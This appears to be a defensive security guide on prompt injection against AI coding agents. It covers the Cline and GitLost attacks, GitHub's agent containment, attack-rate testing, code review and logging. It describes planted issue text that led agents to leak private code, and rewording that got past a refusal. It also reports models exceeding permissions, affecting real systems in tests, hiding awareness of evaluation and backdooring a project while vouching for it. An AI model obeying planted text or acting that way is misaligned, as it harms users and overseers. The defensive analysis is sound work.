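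The investigation produced its first results in five minutes, and Khan later had to clarify that two of the accounts involved were Khan's own. The AI Incident Database lists the actor as unknown and rightly uses "reportedly" for the claim that the actor took this route.

If the reconstruction is correct, the hostile issue appeared 27 days after Khan's first report and 12 days before the public disclosure, so the disclosure did not cause the attack. A maintainer who read the report within three weeks could have prevented the attack. The case also gives researchers a reason to keep a test repository private until the vendor has fixed the flaw.

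### Where one measure would have stopped the attack

The attack needed several weaknesses in a row, so Cline had several chances to stop it. Khan recommended the first three measures below.

| Weakness | Measure | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The issue-sorting agent could run commands | Limit it to reading files and the few GitHub actions that sorting requires | The agent cannot reproduce a bug |
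| The publishing job used files from a shared cache | Build every release from scratch | A few minutes per build |
| The nightly credentials could also publish the main product | Publish nightly versions as a separate package from a separate account | An intruder can still reach the people who test nightly versions |
| Nobody acted on the report | Make one named person responsible for the security inbox, with a deputy | Some staff time each week |
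| The exposed token stayed active | Try the old token after revoking it and check that the registry refuses it | Almost none |
| The token worked from any machine | Accept releases only from an identified workflow | An intruder inside that workflow can still publish |

The third weakness is that the token for nightly releases could also publish production releases, which is easy to miss because the credentials looked separate. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but this rule applied only to the production workflow on GitHub, and the registries did not enforce it. The two extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, so the nightly token could also publish the main extension. An npm token can be tied to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions. Anybody holding the nightly token could therefore publish to every user without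 approval. A company should list what each credential can publish at the registry, whatever its name in the pipeline's settings.

Cline has since adopted the last measure in the table, using a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). The publishing job obtains a signed statement from GitHub that identifies the repository and the workflow, and npm exchanges it for a short-lived credential. This leaves no lasting token to steal, so nobody could have used one eight days after the workflow was removed. Clean builds are still necessary, because if an intruder gets harmful code into the publishing job, it will have the right identity and can publish immediately. The company also has to revoke its old tokens when it switches, or they will keep working.

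For most teams, the first priority is to remove the agent's shell access, which it does not need to sort issues. Without a shell, the stranger's text could not have caused code to run on the runner.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows contains an agent

GitHub Agentic Workflows is GitHub's product for this kind of automation. The user describes a job in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into an Actions workflow with fixed permissions, network destinations and outputs. GitHub opened a public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026) and made the product generally available to free and paying accounts on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

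*Under the hood* describes a threat model in which GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse legitimate ones. The design places several protections around the agent.

The agent runs in its own container, and a firewall limits its internet connections to a list of permitted destinations. Coding agents need compilers and other programs that are already on the runner, so GitHub gives the container a read-only view of the runner's files and hides selected folders by putting empty ones over them. An empty container would be safer, but the workflow's author would have to reinstall every tool and open the firewall to more sites.

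In GitHub's design, the agent runs in a container that holds no secrets. A separate proxy holds the credentials for the language model and forwards the agent's requests to it. A gateway in another container starts the tool servers and holds their credentials. A hijacked agent that searches its own environment should therefore find no key there. In Cline's workflow, by contrast, the agent could reach the Anthropic API key, and the exposure Microsoft found was of the same kind.

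Access to GitHub is read-only while the agent is working. If the agent wants to add a comment or open a pull request, it can only place the proposal in a buffer. Once the agent has exited, ordinary software examines the buffer in three ways:

1. It discards any type of change that the workflow's author did not permit.
2. It enforces a limit on the number of changes, such as three pull requests in one run.
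3. It screens the content, for example to remove secrets or web addresses.

GitHub calls this mechanism "safe outputs". As with CapScope's upper limit on permissions, the rules are fixed before the agent reads anything.

The firewall, the proxy and the gateway also log what passes through them, and the container records sensitive actions such as reading environment variables. An investigator can then compare what the agent requested with what left the system.

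InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A workflow author who grants write access instead of using safe outputs returns to a setup closer to Cline's, so reviewers should treat granting that access as a security decision.

### GitLost

In July 2026, the security firm Noma published an attack on Agentic Workflows, less than a month after its public preview opened. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

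Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written as a routine request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. The issue included a question about the contents of a file in a private repository. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files of both repositories and posted them in a public comment. An outsider could have done this with only a GitHub account.

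Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot refused the planted instruction when it stood alone, but complied after the researchers changed the wording slightly. They found that change by trying variations, which is how attackers defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Neither account gives the number of attempts.

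In Levi's description, the agent did not need to break out of GitHub's protections. mcp.directory's *GitLost* points out that the agent could stay in its container and never touch a key, because a tool server supplied the file. Read-only access did not stop the agent, because it changed nothing in the private repository. The buffer did not stop it either, because the author had permitted comments, a single comment would satisfy almost any limit, and a search for passwords would find nothing in an ordinary README. The logs would show everything, but only after the text was public.

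### Product flaw or misconfiguration

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats the GitLost vulnerability as a defect in GitHub's product, because GitHub had built guardrails against this attack and they failed. On this view, a vendor that invites customers to connect an agent to public issues is responsible for what happens when the agent reads one.

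Expert Insights puts more of the blame on the workflow, which had far more access than it needed. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* supports that view, stating that a workflow cannot read other repositories by default. Somebody has to create an access token that covers them and configure the workflow to use it. Noma ran the attack on its own repositories, so the demonstration does not show how many companies have given their workflows this access.

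Both readings explain part of the case. The workflow could reach the private repository because Noma's researchers had chosen a setting that allowed it, and a default installation would not have leaked the code. But the setting is not unusual. GitHub's announcement of the public preview quotes a customer, the car retailer Carvana, praising changes that span several repositories. A team could follow that example, later connect the workflow to public issues, and never notice that the two decisions together had exposed its private code. Since the product can check which outputs a workflow may produce, it could at least warn an author who adds a token with broad access to a workflow that posts in public.

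Noma disclosed the attack to GitHub before publishing it and proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site.

The same article says that GitLost has no fix in code. Code can't fix the model's tendency to follow planted text, but the leak also required a second step, in which private text went into a public comment. Ordinary software can block that step if it tracks where the text came from.

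### Tracking where data may go

GitHub's research group had already described such a system. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* uses two sets of labels, much as CaMeL does. A secrecy label S records which restricted sources a piece of data came from. An integrity label I records how far the repository's maintainers trust it. For an agent a and a resource r, such as a file or an issue, the rules are:

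- reading requires S(r) ⊆ S(a) and I(r) ⊇ I(a);
- writing requires S(a) ⊆ S(r) and I(r) ⊆ I(a).

Here I(a) is the lowest level of trust that the agent accepts. Under these rules, the agent in GitLost would need the private repository's tag in its secrecy label to read that repository, so S(a) = {private}. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so S(r) = ∅. Because {private} is not a subset of ∅, the software would refuse to post the comment, however the attacker had worded the request.

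GitHub Next acknowledges that the system enforced only the integrity rules at that point. It labelled and tracked data from private repositories but did not stop that data from leaking to another repository, which was the protection needed to prevent GitLost. Full enforcement would have the drawback of preventing an agent with private access from posting anything in public, including harmless replies that used no private information.

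The integrity rules can still keep some hostile issues away from the agent. The workflow's author sets a minimum integrity level, and the software hides anything below it from the agent.

| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and code on the main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
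| None | Content from anonymous users and new users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users whom the maintainers have blocked |

GitHub Next suggests the merged level for agents that review or refactor code. Agents that sort issues need to read issues from the public, so for them it suggests the unapproved level, which excludes only accounts with no history. A patient attacker could get past the unapproved level by making a small, useful contribution first.

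Maintainers can also raise the level of a single issue by adding a label or an emoji reaction. This is a sensible way to let a customer's bug report through, provided that the maintainer first considers what the issue would make the agent do. Noma's issue looked like office correspondence, and a maintainer skimming a long list might well have approved it. The filter also treats anything posted from a maintainer's account as trusted, even if an intruder is using the account.

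As in the earlier attack through GitHub's tool server, limiting what the agent could read would have prevented the leak in Noma's test. The workflow's author can restrict the agent to one named repository or to public repositories. If a workflow needs several repositories, GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends giving the automation its own identity through a GitHub App instead of using an employee's token. The company should give that identity access only to repositories on a written list. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), advises treating everything else an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

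### Permissions for three common jobs

The right permissions depend on who can start the job and who will see its output. The settings below suit a public repository whose owner also has private ones.

| | Labelling issues | Proposing a fix | Publishing a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone who opens an issue | A maintainer who has read the issue | A maintainer who has approved the exact commit |
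| What it can read | The new issue and a list of labels | The issue and that one repository | The approved commit, without a shared cache |
| What it can run | Nothing | Builds and tests, in an isolated container | A fixed release script, with no agent |
| Network access for the agent | The model provider | The model provider and an internal copy of approved packages | None, because there is no agent |
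| What it can change | Up to three labels from the list | One draft pull request | One version of one package |
| Credentials | None that the agent can read | None that the agent can read | A short-lived one for that package |
| Likely worst result | A wrong label | A harmful change reaches a reviewer | A harmful change that the reviewer missed reaches users |

The labelling job is safe enough for strangers to start because a successful attack achieves little. It needs a cap on runs or spending, since one person can open hundreds of issues in an afternoon. Many teams will also want the agent to write a reply, as Cline did. That is reasonable if everything the agent can read is already public and the software removes links from the reply. If links were left in, a planted instruction could make the agent send customers to a harmful website under the project's name.

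A label can also start another workflow. If the agent that sorts issues can apply the label that starts the fixing job, a stranger can start both jobs by opening one issue, without a maintainer checking it first. The agent's list of allowed labels must exclude that one.

The fixing agent should not be able to change workflow files, instruction files or release scripts, because those changes would affect later jobs with more access than the agent. Its draft pull request is also untrusted code. The pipeline will normally test the draft automatically, and those tests must run without secrets until somebody has read the change. Otherwise the agent could write a test that reads a key it could not reach itself.

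An agent adds little to publishing, because a release should follow the same steps every time and a script does that more cheaply and predictably. If the team wants an agent to write the release notes, a separate job can run the agent beforehand, without the publishing credentials, and pass on only the text. The release script should publish that text without ever running any part of it.

This division may seem excessive for a small project, particularly if one person maintains the repository and approves their own releases. Even then, keeping the agent out of the job that holds the publishing credential takes little work.

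## Testing the agent before giving it wider use

Permissions that look sensible in a settings file can still let an attack through, because the model, the harness, the sandbox and the tools affect one another. In an acceptance test, testers attack the whole agent while it does work typical of the organisation, before more people or repositories depend on it.

### Why a score for the model does not carry over to the agent

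Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a classifier that looks for requests related to hacking. When the classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In one test of planted instructions in coding tasks, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The attacks in those 369 may have been easier to resist, since the classifier had not flagged the requests. Even so, a company that tested Fable 5.1 without its classifier would have learned little about Opus 4.8, which its developers would mostly be using during an attack.

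The published score for Fable 5 changed for a similar reason. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a coding attack success rate of 0.41% from Anthropic's June card, but the September card gives 9.70%. The September tests were the first to include the switch to Opus 4.8. The switch probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because Opus 4.8 had a rate of only 2.09% in June. Either the attacks also became stronger, or Opus 4.8 does worse when it takes over from another model.

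Smaller settings also affect the results. Against a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the planted instruction in 19.47% of attempts when it reasoned before answering and in 40.30% when it did not. Gray Swan, the security firm that ran these tests, mislabelled some earlier runs because a change in the API's defaults turned reasoning on. A company can make the same mistake, so it should save the full configuration with each result: the versions of the model and harness, the reasoning setting, the permission files, the tools and the instruction files.

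### What to put in the test

The best test tasks are ones the organisation has already finished, because it knows what a good result looks like. A team might take 30 closed bug reports, set-up jobs and test runs from its own repositories and prepare a clean copy and several hostile copies of each. CIPR and TrojanBench can supply cases of poisoned repositories. The team should add cases for every other source of outside text the agent will read, such as error reports or public issues.

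Each hostile copy should contain a fake secret, and a mock server should stand in for the attacker's, as in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Testers can then tell whether a theft succeeded without interpreting the transcript. The fake secret should have the format and location of a real one, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic found signs in Fable 5.1's internal activity that the model sometimes detected that it was being evaluated without mentioning it.

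A mock server detects only theft. To detect sabotage, the team has to compare the files the agent changed with those the task required it to change, and check the finished code for the planted flaw.

The team should report these results separately:

- **Attack success:** the share of hostile runs in which the attacker's goal was achieved.
- **Warnings:** how often the agent raised an alarm, whether it did so before the harm, and how often it raised one on a clean copy.
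- **Useful work:** the share of tasks completed, on clean and hostile copies.
- **Overstepping:** actions on clean copies that nobody authorised.

Measuring useful work matters because an agent that crashes at the start gets a perfect security score, as the failed runs in the poisoned-skill experiment showed. An agent can also exceed its authority without being attacked. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions more often than its predecessor, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

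The test machine must not be able to reach real systems. The UK AI Security Institute left internet access on when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three other cases, in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests. An ordinary coding test is less dangerous because those models had been told to hack something, but the hostile copies also contain instructions to cause harm.

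The test should use the network permissions planned for deployment. The team can keep the same list of permitted addresses and have mock servers answer at each one.

### The latest published scores for coding

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. They come from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. Shade makes 200 attempts per scenario, or 8,000 in all. An attempt succeeds if the agent follows the planted instruction. The table gives the share of successful attempts and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models reasoned before answering. "Filter" means Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

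| Model | Earlier attacker, no filter | Earlier attacker, filter | Stronger attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

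Which model looks safer depends on the attacker. Without a filter, Opus 5 looks more than three times as safe as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but clearly less safe against the stronger one. Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive because a real attacker does not know the deployment and risks detection with each try. This is a fair reason not to read 56.87% as a forecast, though it applies less to popular open-source projects, where an attacker can practice the attack beforehand.

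Fable 5.1 did far better on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which uses 1,804 attacks that people had devised against other models. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success, whereas the model resisted fewer than half of the attacks in another coding test. The main difference is that the benchmark's attacks were fixed, while the other test used an attacker trained on its scenarios.

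Coding scores also do not cover an agent that operates a browser or desktop. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment in February 2026. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

Two later Anthropic models have their own cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Its card has a section on prompt injection, and Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A team deploying either model should start from that model's card rather than an earlier one.

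OpenAI's results are harder to apply to coding. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker typed directly into the chat, and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. NeuralTrust quotes robustness scores of 1.000 for connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 for function calling, the general way a model requests a tool. If 0.910 is the share of attacks resisted, about 9% succeeded. That figure is much more relevant to a coding agent than 0.05%, though neither comes from testing Codex in a repository. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also covers two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, and a company running either cannot rely on Sol's scores.

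The nearest comparable figure for Google is in Anthropic's card. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers had a 9.2% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest rate for any model from another developer, compared with 1.0% against Fable 5.1. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These figures combine coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, and the other models may have had different safeguards, so the large gaps are more informative than the exact numbers.

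Developers sometimes correct these cards. Anthropic revised its June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publication, and OpenAI changed some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores in September because of a misconfigured test. A team that uses a published score in a decision should save a dated copy of the card.

### From AgentDojo to government-backed competitions

AgentDojo (2024) let researchers compare defences under the same conditions, but its standard attacks are fixed and its office tasks involve no code repositories. A good score is now weak evidence that a coding agent is secure, as adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed. AutoDojo and Shade adapt their attacks to the target, while CIPR and TrojanBench use real repositories. Gray Swan updates its benchmark with attacks from regular public competitions.

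The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, drew similar lessons from its own early experiments. It advises evaluators to keep shared tests up to date, adapt the attacks to new systems, report results for each task as well as the average, and allow the attacker several attempts.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute later worked with Gray Swan on one of its competitions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. They hijacked every model at least once. Some models were hijacked much more often than others, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

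Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. The most useful attacks for a team to borrow for its test are therefore those that succeeded against a robust model. The team learns very little if its agent resists only attacks collected from weak models.

CAISI also tested DeepSeek's models and found them easier to hijack than leading US models. The hijacked DeepSeek models sometimes sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. These results are for particular versions, so a company considering a newer DeepSeek model should test it rather than assume they still apply.

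### What a low rate or a clean result means

Suppose each exposure to hostile text succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 200,

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

An agent that resists 99% of attacks has about an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 attacks. A large company with a public issue tracker could face that many fairly quickly.

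Now suppose the team runs 300 independent trials and no attack succeeds. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the p for which 300 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If an agent passes every trial, 3 divided by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate. An agent that passes all 300 trials may therefore still have a 1% failure rate, which would make at least one failure likely within 200 exposures.

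Repeating the same attack does not produce independent trials. If the 300 runs consist of 60 attacks repeated five times each, and each attack either always works or always fails, the team has effectively run 60 trials and can rule out only success rates above about 5%. Successes clustered strongly in Anthropic's tests. With the filter on, the earlier attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts on Fable 5.1. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 39 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 18 did. Some of a company's tasks probably carry a much higher risk than the average, and others a lower one.

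Attackers who learn from failure violate the assumption in a more harmful way, because they can use each failed attempt to improve the next. An attacker who starts with a 1% chance of success and gains one percentage point after every failure has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 19 attempts. At a constant 1%, reaching that chance would take 200 attempts. The steady gain is hypothetical, but the system behind TrojanBench improved its attacks in a similar way. Once a revised attack works, the attacker can also use it on every other organisation with the same set-up.

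Part of the acceptance test should let testers revise their attacks. A colleague who knows the agent well can spend a day or two changing the hostile text after each failure, and the team should record how many tries each success took. The results won't reduce to a single percentage, but this kind of test is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

### Setting a pass mark by the possible damage

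It makes more sense to base the pass mark for each test on the worst effect of one successful attack than to use a single mark, such as "under 1%", for all of them. A single mark would treat a wrong label and a stolen signing key as equally bad.

| Worst effect of one success | Reasonable pass mark | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label or a misleading summary | A few per cent, as long as corrections take less time than the agent saves | Narrow the task or improve the filter |
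| Flawed code in a draft that somebody will review | A low rate, and reviewers who find most of the planted flaws in a trial | Limit which files the agent can change |
| Theft of private code or a live key, or a change to production | No successes, and a limit outside the model that blocks the effect | Remove the access, then test again |

With 200 hostile issues a month, a 5% success rate in the first row would mean about ten wrong labels, which a maintainer can fix in minutes. In the last row, even a 1% rate would mean two thefts a month on average.

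Testing the model cannot realistically justify the access in the last row. To show with 95% confidence that the risk over 200 exposures is at most 5%, a team would need about 11,700 independent trials without a successful attack. Running them would take one machine 16 days at two minutes each, and coming up with that many different attacks would be much harder.

The sandbox's limits on the agent are far easier to test than the model's resistance to attack. The team replaces the model with a short script that acts like a fully deceived agent. The script tries to read a stand-in key, contact an address that is not on the permitted list and edit a protected file. A sandbox rule normally treats the same action the same way every time, so a few runs of each attempt are enough to find a rule that does not work. If any attempt succeeds, the agent fails the test, whatever its attack success rate.

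### When to test again

A new model version always requires the full test, even if its developer describes it as safer. The Norwegian research institute Simula found in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking planted instructions than before, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. The full test is also required when a provider changes the model that takes over after a classifier triggers.

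An agent also needs the full test before it receives wider permissions, such as a new tool or plugin, a new network destination, access to another repository or a new credential. Each of these can increase the worst possible damage even if the attack success rate stays the same. A new kind of work requires the full test too, because passing it on bug fixes does not show that the agent is safe when setting up strangers' projects.

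After a harness update, an edit to an instruction file or a change to a default, a smaller test of perhaps 50 runs is usually enough, together with the script that checks the limits. The test should include every attack that has succeeded against the agent before, plus a few recent public ones. If any attack succeeds, the team runs the full test before rolling the change out more widely.

A hosted service can change without an update on the customer's side, so the team should also run the smaller set on a schedule, such as once a week. The team should record which model answered in each run, if the provider discloses it.

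## Reviewing changes, logging actions and responding to incidents

An agent that passed its acceptance test may still meet a planted instruction that the test did not cover. Review is then the last chance to catch a harmful change before it reaches users. If reviewers miss the change, the company needs records good enough to establish what the agent did.

### What a reviewer has to look for

Suppose the customer's report about the parser contained a planted instruction, and the agent has opened a draft pull request that does stop the crash. A reviewer who only checks whether the fix works will approve it.

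Reviewers can spot much of what a steered agent might add by checking the list of changed files. A new dependency appears in the project's package list and in the lockfile, which records exact package versions and is often too long to read. The reviewer should ask why a parser fix needs another package. A changed test may no longer check for the flaw that the agent introduced, so the pipeline should also run the tests from the main branch against the new code. A bug fix rarely needs to alter pipeline or instruction files, so the reviewer should send such edits back to be submitted as a separate request.

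Software can detect all of these changes from the file names and hold the merge until the right person approves. People should spend most of their review time on subtle flaws in otherwise correct code, which software can't detect this way, especially in code that checks input, permissions or certificates. For example, a parser might handle the customer's file correctly but no longer limit file size.

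### Review capacity

Many companies have less time to review each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

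The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers left a written comment on 39% of pull requests before the change and on 21% after it. The share they approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The volume of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, which implies that roughly nine times as many had no human review (32% of 3.1, compared with 11% of 1).

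The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is little evidence against sabotage, because developers don't revert flaws they haven't noticed. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitor which code people no longer read. Changes to dependencies, tests, pipelines, instruction files or security checks should always require human review.

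Human review is even rarer in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found that 61% had no review. Of those that were reviewed, AI tools alone reviewed 59% and people alone reviewed 10%. A person took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. But a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's. A company that measures oversight by counting human comments will therefore overestimate it. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that where review was shallow, defects introduced by AI persisted longer and spread to more files and repositories.

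### How many flaws reviewers find

Even a reviewer with enough time still misses many problems. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs with deliberately added problems. The developers found a median of 50% of them, with or without a GPT-4 review to start from. Those given the GPT-4 review concentrated on the lines it had flagged and found few of the problems it had missed. Tufano and colleagues therefore advise inspecting the code before consulting an automated review. GPT-4 is long out of date, but developers probably still concentrate on the lines an automated review flags. Most of the added problems made code harder to maintain rather than less secure, so the 50% figure may not apply to planted vulnerabilities.

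In an experiment with 150 participants, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022, *Less is More*). Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaw. A company can add a request to focus on security to its pull request template in a few minutes.

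AI reviewers have the time that people lack, but they also miss many mistakes. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude models the same 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework. Fifty-five of the patches passed the original tests but were wrong by a stricter standard, because of ordinary errors rather than sabotage. The models' effort setting controls how much work they do before answering.

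| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Average cost at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | $0.01 |

Opus raised few false alarms, rejecting only 2 of the 35 correct patches at each setting. The table may understate the models' performance, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked. Asking the same model again is unlikely to help much, since Opus gave the same verdict every time when 20 of its reviews were repeated at high effort.

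In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three AI reviewers caught 85 to 91% of planted flaws, and a reviewer from a second vendor caught about two thirds of those that a Claude reviewer missed. If one reviewer misses 15% and another catches two thirds of those, about 5% get past both. The reviewers were looking specifically for exploitable defects, so the higher rates do not show that sabotage is easier to spot than an honest mistake. The results do support using a second vendor, which would cost little at the prices in the table.

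### Why an AI reviewer can fail with the author

An AI reviewer often reads the same customer report and code comments as the agent that wrote the change. A planted instruction in that text can reach both, and if they are the same model, wording that steered the agent will probably steer the reviewer too. The reviewer may also miss the same flaws as the agent. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to check their own code for vulnerabilities in 89 cases where a formal proof had established that one existed, and the models missed 19.

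The author's description of a code change can mislead a reviewer even if it contains no instruction. In *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), Melo, Fogliato and colleagues gave eight AI reviewers changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities, varying only the description. Reviewers sometimes rejected a change under one description and approved identical code under another. They often caught claims that the changed code contradicted, but tended to accept claims they could not check. The strongest models were much harder to mislead than the rest. However, each attack was a single attempt, so the test did not include an attacker who learns from rejections.

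Melo and colleagues recommend treating descriptions, comments and reported test results as untrusted. The reviewer should list the claims they make and check each one against the code, the tests and the project's history. A company can split this review into two passes. The reviewer first sees only the developer's original request and the changed code, then receives the description and checks its claims. Comments in the code can still contain planted text, so the AI reviewer should not have permission to merge changes.

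An identifiable person at the company should give final approval. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes an August report from the UK AI Security Institute on a model that, during testing, tried to backdoor a real project and vouched for its own change. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers of AI-written changes look for credible evidence of testing and a clearly accountable person. The developer who assigned the task can be that person if they can explain every changed file, but somebody else should approve the merge.

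### Records that let an investigator reconstruct a run

A team may discover a harmful change weeks after the merge, when the developer no longer remembers the session. The investigator then needs six kinds of record.

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer's words, account and time | Whether a person asked for the action |
| Material read | Files, pages and tool results, with versions or copies | Where a planted instruction came from |
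| Tool calls | Each command, its arguments and its result | What the agent did |
| Approvals | Who or what approved, and the text they saw | Whether anybody knowingly allowed it |
| Network decisions | Destination, time, and whether the proxy allowed it | Whether data could have left |
| Resulting changes | Commits, saved notes, settings and files outside the project | What somebody has to undo |

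The log should keep copies of outside material, because an attacker can edit or delete an issue after the agent has read it. The approval record should also include the sandbox mode and approval policy in force at the time. Without both, an investigator who finds a command with no logged approval cannot tell whether the agent should have asked for one.

Codex can export user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, tool server use and network decisions. In the configuration that OpenAI published, the logs go first to a collector on the developer's own machine. A company that copies this setup should immediately forward the logs to storage that the developer's account cannot alter, because a hijacked agent with the developer's permissions might delete local copies. It should also put the session identifier in every commit, so that an investigator can trace a suspicious line of code to the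 run that produced it. In build pipelines, the firewall, proxy and gateway logs described earlier serve the same purpose.

Someone also has to keep a list of where all these records are stored. Anthropic used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which Claude gained access to real systems during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found only in August, which contained another incident, from January 2026.

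### Combining agent logs with endpoint alerts

Endpoint security software watches a computer for suspicious activity. It can report that Codex started a program or opened a connection, but not why. At OpenAI, an AI triage agent investigates these alerts by reading the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals and any network decisions. It then reports to the security team whether the event appears to be expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something that needs escalation.

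The triage agent should save a lot of time when the coding agent has done something unusual that the developer asked for. But the triage agent also reads tool results, so planted text that misled the coding agent could mislead it too. OpenAI has its security team review the assessments but gives no figures for how often they are wrong. Other companies should at least prevent the triage agent from closing an alert by itself if the coding agent read a credential or contacted an unapproved address.

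### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

OpenAI has turned on the setting that records its staff's prompts. Without that record, an investigator often can't tell whether an action came from the developer or from planted text. In Anthropic's internal exercise, the instruction to steal credentials was in the prompt the employee pasted, so a log without prompts would not have shown the cause.

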